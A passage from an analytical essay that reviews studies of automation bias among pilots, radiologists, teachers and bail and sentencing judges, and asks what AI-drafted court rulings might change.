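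Even so, students who used the aid did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it. They got roughly eleven more events right where the aid was correct and six fewer where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five, though people might well become more careful before then.

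Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

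In work with airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. If judges' memories work the same way, a judge could sincerely say that she had checked a draft against the file when she had not.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest reason is that people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that recorded where radiologists looked while they read breast scans. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71 to 39 percent. The radiologists also looked at these scans less, with fewer fixations and shorter gazes. Telling them to think harder about what they saw would have helped little, because they had barely looked at the tumours.

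Evidence is mixed on whether a heavy workload makes people defer more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of cancerous cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. The rate was the same under time pressure, but the experts' errors were larger. These are simple counts from a reduced sample, so they don't rule out an effect of workload on how often people defer.

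People may defer to automated advice more because it is hard to check than because they are short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify independently. A pilot can read a gauge in a second, but a judge might need a day to read the exhibits to a motion.

Trust also builds over a run of correct outputs. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues designed the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* to create such a run. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

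| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but the setting was artificial. The study used no AI product, and the researchers made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong. The radiologists also didn't rate the scans without any suggestion, so part of the gap between the columns comes from the help they got from correct suggestions.

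People may check a tool less when it is more accurate, so it may not do less damage even though it gives them fewer wrong answers to follow. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People can also rely on a tool whose accuracy they underestimate. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

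The last of the usual explanations is shared blame. People tend to put in less effort when a group is responsible for a task, and a computer may count as a member of the group. The students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. For the same reason, adding a second reviewer to each AI draft may reduce a court's errors less than expected.

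Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to impose accountability, performance didn't change significantly. Perhaps careful pilots are just more likely to feel accountable. A rule that judges must review every draft also imposes accountability.

### Doctors using language models

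Recent trials with doctors test advice written by a language model, which is closer to what courts are buying. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

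Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included them scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Only half of the second group's recommendations were faulty, so if the errors lowered scores only in those cases, the drop was roughly 28 points per case. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 percent of doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

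The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and only one doctor did worse overall.

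These doctors weren't following blindly, since those who had been right when the model was wrong kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. But much depended on the citations. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the linked sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, an AI draft ruling with a link to the file after every sentence would look well supported almost all the time.

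The same trial can make deference look rare or common, depending on which decisions are counted. Doctors abandoned a right answer in 23 of 736 decisions (3 percent), but when they were right and the model was wrong, they deferred to it in 17 of 48 cases (35 percent). The first figure is low partly because the model was usually right. The 7 percent in the pathology experiment has the same weakness, since the 560 assessments include all those where the advice was good.

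Some trials find little deference even by the stricter measure. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers found that adopting the error made the pathologist's reading worse in 12 of those (10%). This rate may be a better guide than Dratsch's figures to how often skilled people defer to a good tool's errors on familiar work.

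A trial in real clinics offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. If doctor and chatbot usually agreed, the notes would have looked alike even if the doctors had deferred every time.

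### Teachers and the harsh grade

Most of these studies compare advice from a machine with no advice, which leaves open whether people defer to machines in particular or to any confident suggestion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers by changing only the stated source of the advice.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, which made the proposal too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer and a fair mark of 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI grader and asked each teacher for their own mark.

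When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up an average of 1.59 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. The difference is about 14 percent before statistical adjustment and 22 percent after it. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference, though that estimate is imprecise.

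So the AI label made only a small difference. Even when the harsh mark carried a colleague's name and teachers had the checklist in front of them, their final marks were off by nearly half as much as the proposed mark. Most of the error seems to come from anchoring, the effect of seeing any proposed figure first, and a clerk's memo can anchor a judge too.

Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This attribution is less certain, because the teachers were asked for those views after marking and may have been justifying their marks, and because the paper is inconsistent about whether the AI label raised or lowered their opinion of the grader's ability. The label's effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.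 If a similar asymmetry exists in courts, it would work against defendants, because judges would correct unduly severe recommendations less often than unduly lenient ones.

### People who reject good advice

Older research found the opposite problem. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it still forecast better than they did. They were more forgiving of their own mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and many later writers took it to mean that people distrust algorithms in general.

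Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm fail chose it more often than they chose a human forecast. Logg and colleagues ran six experiments of their own. In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, and the researchers described it either as other people's average estimate or as the output of an algorithm.

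The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the first guess and the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and settled on 152 moved 9 pounds out of 20, or 45 percent. On average, participants moved 45 percent of the way when the advice came from an algorithm and 30 percent when it came from people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have been more accurate if they had moved further.

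Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A judge with twenty years' experience might easily do the same, at least when given a prediction without an explanation on a subject she thinks she knows.

People may also choose which advice to accept based on what they already believe, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. In three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2023, they found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, though, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

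The third experiment used civil servants and did not find the pattern. The officials may have been wary because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the benefits system, or the effect may be fragile. If the effect is real, it would be a serious problem in court, because a judge could override risk scores at a reasonable rate overall while accepting their errors mostly for one group of defendants.

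### The pair against the better of the two

People sometimes follow bad advice and reject good advice, so adding a person to an AI may not improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly, the gap between two averages in standard deviations), but they fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

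The pair's relative performance depended largely on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. The pair fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better, but beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the pair 69 percent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the pair 90 percent. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore advice about it, though Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test this.

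The people judging hotel reviews did worse than the AI because they overrode it, and were wrong more often than right when they did. This shortfall doesn't measure deference, since someone who deferred every time would score exactly what the AI scores. Supporters of Volokh's argument would expect the same kind of loss from a judge who insists on having her own view of a better adviser's draft.

The results are similar for newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, with only small human audits. The second figure is much less secure than the first because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI working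 alone, but it is consistent with the medical trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI help improved doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial, whether the doctor or the AI gave the first opinion, but the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Both analyses found better results when people and AI divided the work than when both decided the same question, but few experiments in the first analysis had divided the work, and the gain there wasn't statistically significant. A court could divide the work by having software assemble the record and leaving the ruling to the judge, which is closer to how the federal judges in the 2025 survey were already using AI.

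### What carries over to judging

The tendency to search less probably applies to judges too, since it isn't specific to cockpits or scans. Expertise offers only partial protection. The very experienced radiologists did better than their juniors but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) notes that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

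Other results are harder to apply to judges. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI only when they should. Twenty of them used novices, and most of the 22 had people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, as the dermatologists did. A judge who reads the AI draft first has no earlier answer to defend, so these experiments may understate how much she would defer.

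Judges usually have more time than the people in these experiments. Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red, while a judge may have days to decide a motion. The extra time should help if she uses it to read the file. Bail decisions can be much faster. The Kentucky judges made theirs by telephone in a few minutes, and studies of such judges are a better guide to bail than aviation studies are.

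Adversarial argument is probably the biggest difference between courts and these other fields. Nobody in a radiology department has the job of arguing that the AI is wrong, but the builder's lawyer knows what is on page forty and will bring it up at the hearing if a tentative ruling ignores it. The co-pilots in Skitka's study didn't reduce errors, but they shared the pilot's task and had no stake of their own, whereas a lawyer has a client who is about to lose. Adversarial argument should work especially well against omission errors, provided the losing side sees the draft, or at least gets a hearing, and has someone able to answer it.

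Appeal is a weaker protection, because it comes months later and many people can't afford it. It might even make matters slightly worse if trial judges come to rely on the appeals court to catch their mistakes. None of the experiments tested appeal or adversarial argument, so we can only infer their value against automation bias.

Finally, the researchers in all these experiments knew the right answer, such as that the engine was not on fire or that the exercise deserved 8 out of 10. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is harder to detect where no such benchmark exists, as with ethical judgements and life choices. Many rulings also lack a benchmark. This is a problem for judges as well as researchers, because people in the aversion experiments lost confidence in an algorithm only after seeing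 it fail, and a judge who signs a bad draft will often hear nothing more about it. After a hundred drafts without a complaint, she may trust the tool much as Dratsch's radiologists did after ten correct suggestions, although nobody has checked whether her hundred drafts were correct.

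## Do judges follow algorithmic recommendations?

The people in those experiments were pilots, doctors, teachers and students. Courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to also study judges deciding real cases. The results seem to conflict. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed many bail decisions, while elsewhere judges override recommendations so often that some researchers see no sign of over-reliance.

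### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky's law of June 2011 instead added a recommendation to risk levels that were already available to judges. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013.

She first compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation (a difference-in-differences design). Anything else that made Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer should have affected both groups. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50 percent.

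High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Those with a score of 13 got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although the formula rates them as almost equally risky. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the line than just above it. The recommendation can't explain that whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Judges were lenient to 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

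Before June 2011 judges could ignore the risk level, and the new law required them to consider it, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were now hearing "moderate" for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 9.9 points after the law and by 7.9 points before it. If judges react to a label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law. The other 20 percent could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation's effect in these marginal cases is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

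The 30 to 40 percent and the 50 percent describe different defendants, so the first figure is not a corrected version of the second. Albright could not make the same correction for the whole low- and moderate-risk group, so the 50 percent remains an upper limit.

The bottom of the range is also uncertain, because Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law and the calculation assumes the 80 percent is exact. If judges had used the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would allow for the recommendation having had no effect on marginal cases. A simpler check makes it unlikely that there was no effect. When someone with no risk factors is arrested for a misdemeanour, the judge learns nothing new from the "low risk" label, yet lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

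The recommendation had a large effect on decisions, but even after the law, judges overrode it for roughly half of the defendants it covered, either setting money bail or ordering detention.

### Sharing the blame

The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendants, so Albright attributes their changed decisions to liability, by which she means blame. A judge may face angry press coverage or lose an election if a released defendant commits a crime. But judges rarely hear about it when they set money bail for someone who would have behaved well, because a person in jail cannot show how they would have behaved if released.

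In Albright's model, the judge weighs one cost against the other. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released, and *c* the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *d* be the expected cost of setting money bail, which is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by how much that would cost the judge. The judge sets money bail when

*p* × *c* > *d*.

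Suppose *p* is 0.25, *c* is 5 and *d* is 1. The judge's expected blame for release is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is more than *d*, so she sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one. If he disappears, the judge can now say she followed the official advice, so *c* falls to 3.5. Her expected blame for release is now 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, which is less than *d*, so she doesn't set money bail, even though she thinks the defendant is as risky as before.

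With these numbers, the recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk is between 20 and about 29 percent. The judge would have released lower-risk defendants even without the recommendation, and she still sets money bail for higher-risk ones. In this model, a recommendation can therefore affect outcomes even if judges reject it in many cases.

Albright tested the blame model against only one rival, in which recommendations matter solely because they convey predictions. Under that rival, judges' decisions in Kentucky should not have changed, but they did. Other explanations would also predict a change. The advice came from a statute, and some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Judges may also have anchored on the recommendation, or followed it because they were busy and would otherwise have had to give a reason. Albright's direct evidence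 on blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant committed a lethal crime, because the defendant's bail had been low and hadn't matched the risk assessment.

Elections provide a better test because they make a mistake more serious for the judge without changing the software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Of the 55 judges in their data, 17 faced re-election in 2017. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour. Rates of missed court dates and rearrests hardly changed. The blame model predicts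 this pattern, since releasing someone against official advice is most dangerous for a judge when voters are watching. The same pattern would appear if judges get tougher before elections on anyone who looks dangerous, with or without a score.

Interviews suggest that judges differ in how much they use algorithmic risk scores. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed criminal court judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that they used pretrial scores selectively, partly to get through crowded dockets and partly to share responsibility for their decisions. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's risk tool for sentencing because they thought it gave them no useful information. Pruss attributes this less to a dislike of algorithms than to local habits, changes that the state's sentencing commission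 made after public protests, and poor communication with the judges.

### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), this was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. The judge at a first hearing chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

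In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 percent when they didn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have existed without the software, and showing judges the recommendation increased it by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

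In the same data, recommendations of cash bail had more influence than recommendations of signature bonds. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the advice and in 52 percent when they saw it. When it recommended a signature bond, the figures were 85 and 89 percent, so there was less room for agreement to rise. Overall, judges used cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the advice.

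Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the advice reduced errors. They counted two kinds: a signature bond for someone who went on to miss court or be arrested, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because it depends on what the defendant would have done if given a signature bond. But random assignment made the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share of each would have behaved on a signature bond. If judges gave signature bonds to fewer of those people in one group, they must have set cash bail for correspondingly more of them. The researchers could therefore compare the groups' error rates without knowing either rate, and they found no significant difference.

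One reason is that the advice wasn't very good. On its own, the tool would have made more errors than the judges did, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and violent arrests. A language model the researchers tried also did worse than the judges, but models have improved a lot since 2024. If both kinds of error matter equally, Dane County's judges were right not to follow the tool more closely.

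*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. The judges held no hearings and heard from no lawyers. They used an online file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they chose to look up and, in about half the cases, the tool's assessment. They were much harsher than the tool, which recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. In those cases, judges released 20 percent of defendants when they didn't see the recommendation and 28 percent when they did.

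That is a rise of 8 percentage points, or nearly 40 percent, which is close to Albright's estimate for marginal cases in Kentucky. The Utah judges still rejected more than 70 percent of the release recommendations they saw. Whether the extra releases were good decisions depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues found that decisions made with the tool are better if cash bail is considered very harmful in itself, but for many other choices of values the data are inconclusive.

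Both trials may understate the tool's influence. The same judges saw the recommendation in some cases and not in others, and a judge who learns which kinds of defendants the tool rates as low risk may use that knowledge in cases where she sees no recommendation.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail is supposed to depend on risk, but a sentence also has to reflect what the defendant deserves. In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide in sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, aiming to keep the least risky quarter out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

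*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the risk-score cutoff for recommending diversion from jail or prison. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the defendants recommended for diversion. Many of these sentences came out of plea bargains, so prosecutors must have made some of the choices recorded as judges' decisions.

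Across the state, the score changed who went to jail or prison but not how many people did. Lower-risk defendants got shorter sentences and higher-risk defendants got longer ones. If the score had improved judges' knowledge of risk, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. The score's influence also seemed to fade over time.

Judges departed from the recommendations partly because they had aims that were not part of the score. In the formula, youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, whereas courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who overrides the tool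 for a nineteen-year-old may accept its prediction but still think the defendant deserves another chance. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

Other uses of discretion are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew after it was introduced. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. This leniency resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments on public officials.

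Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provides some unexpected support for Albright's blame model. The state designed it only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores. Defendants just above a cutoff did get longer sentences than those just below it, but overall incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell after the state introduced the tool. Judges had told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has far worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame, which let them be more lenient than they had dared to be. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. It remains a hypothesis, and judges may instead have concluded from the scores that most sex offenders were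 less dangerous than they had thought.

### Which overrides help

A judge can override a recommendation because she has information that the software lacks, or because she is mistaken. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish these two kinds of override in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk assessment.

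A judge who overrides the tool to release more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she is excellent at judging risk. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent it rated safest. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

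Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.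 The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Mercy doesn't seem to explain the poor results in this city, though it might in Virginia. Judges here may by law consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they separated defendants by age, race and charge.

The findings look inconsistent with Dane County, where the judges did better than the tool. The two courts' tools may have differed in quality, but the researchers also measured performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted every unnecessary cash bail as an error, so a harsh tool was bound to score badly. Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate in advance, so they tested only how well the judge and the algorithm chose whom to release, not whether either was too harsh or too lenient. A tool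 could easily rank defendants better than judges do and still make worse recommendations because its cutoff was badly chosen.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Most of these studies report how often judges agree with the tool, which is not a reliable measure of whether they defer to it or decide independently.

In the appendix to their election study, Angelova and colleagues report that judges overrode the algorithm in 23 percent of cases, so they agreed with it in 77 percent. This is weak evidence of deference, because much of the agreement could be due to chance. The algorithm recommended release in 80 percent of cases, and the judges released 84 percent of defendants. If both had picked defendants at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 70 percent of the time. When the algorithm recommended detention, the judges released the defendant anyway in about two-thirds of cases.

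Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and a judge overrides it in 30 cases chosen at random. She will overturn about 27 correct recommendations and 3 wrong ones, leaving about 66 correct decisions, and she will still have followed about 7 of the tool's 10 mistakes. Other judges could override just as often and get very different results.

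| Which 30 recommendations the judge overrides | Tool's mistakes followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 wrong ones and 20 correct ones | 0 | 80 |
| 30 at random | 7 | 66 |
| 30 correct ones | 10 | 60 |

All three judges agree with the tool 70 percent of the time, even though the third follows all its mistakes and overrides only good advice. By that measure, she is as independent as the first judge.

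To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided alone and which decision was right, and they can't learn either from how often judges agree with the algorithm. A randomised trial can show what judges would have decided alone, at least on average. Whether a decision was right is partly observable in bail cases, and much less so in sentencing.

### Modest effects or large ones?

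Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no evidence of over-reliance, which they think should ease fears of automation bias among lawyers. They base this on findings that errors did not change in Dane County, that judges often override the tools, and that the influence of Virginia's score faded over time. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* similarly reports that judges often ignore the tools in bail decisions and that adopting them has done little to reduce money bail or detention.

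Albright's figure of 30 to 40 percent doesn't sound modest. Her work is missing from both the references and the list of studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, although a version has existed since 2019. The Utah results appeared in June 2026, after the period the review mainly covers. But much of the gap between a "modest" effect and a large one disappears when we put the results on the same scale.

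| Place and group | Shift towards the recommendation, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Kentucky, near the line between moderate and high risk | 4.6 to 6.2 |
| Kentucky, all low- and moderate-risk defendants | Up to 15 |
| Virginia, near the cutoff for diversion | 6 |
| Dane County, all cases | 5.6 |
| Utah, cases with a release recommendation | 8 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since some describe only borderline defendants and others a whole caseload. Still, apart from the second row, they are very close. A recommendation seems to change about one decision in fifteen. That is a large proportional increase in leniency in Kentucky and Utah, where judges were rarely lenient to begin with, but it is barely noticeable in Dane County, where judges mostly agreed with the tool already.

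The second row is the outlier, and differences between the settings could explain it. Kentucky's cutoff was far more lenient than its judges had been, so the advice conflicted with existing practice in an unusually large number of cases. The advice also had the authority of a statute, which ought to protect judges from blame better than a foundation's scoring tool does. And Kentucky judges decided in minutes by telephone. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the Utah judges also decided without a hearing and their decisions changed less.

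The evidence better supports what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say about accuracy. Albright measured whether the recommendation changed decisions, but her results don't show whether the changes made them better or worse. The Dane County trial measured errors and found no significant change. Both results can be true, because a recommendation can improve some decisions and worsen about as many others.

For the same reason, the trial is weak evidence against over-reliance. The total could have stayed the same even if judges followed bad advice in some cases and benefited from good advice in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 figures, 70 percent is the rate at which judges agreed with recommendations they had not seen.

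The review's summary of older studies may also understate how much algorithms influence judges. It describes a pooled reduction in incarceration from 22 observational studies as small, but the odds ratio was 0.63. If courts would otherwise lock up half of all defendants, that means locking up about 39 percent, which is not a small reduction. The estimate may well be wrong, though, because more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

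The most direct evidence that judges follow mistaken recommendations comes from sentencing guidelines, which are older and simpler than risk scores. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. According to Albright's summary, recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the study as an example of anchoring when judges decide without AI, but don't consider it in their discussion of over-reliance. The trials in Dane County and Utah included no recommendations known to be miscalculated.

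## What changes when the proposal is a written draft?

The recommendations in those studies changed roughly one decision in fifteen, and none came with text that a judge could sign. A draft ruling supplies facts and reasons as well as an outcome, so it can influence parts of the judge's work that a score can't.

### What a draft settles before the judge starts

For the motion over the builder's emails, a language model could write two competent drafts from the same file. In the first, the question is whether the builder may withhold emails that bear on why the roof leaked. That draft cites cases on how widely each side may search the other's documents, and grants the motion. In the second, the question is whether the builder must hand over emails that the homeowner's lawyer already has. That draft cites cases on needless duplication, and denies the motion. Every sentence in both drafts could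 be accurate, but a judge who accepts either draft's version of the question has more or less accepted its answer.

If she receives only the draft that grants the motion, checking its citations won't tell her that it asks the wrong question.

The order of the facts may also matter. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which judges assessing criminal cases were influenced by the order of the evidence and by evaluations made along the way. A draft sets the order in which the judge reads the facts and gives her an evaluation before she has seen the rest of the file.

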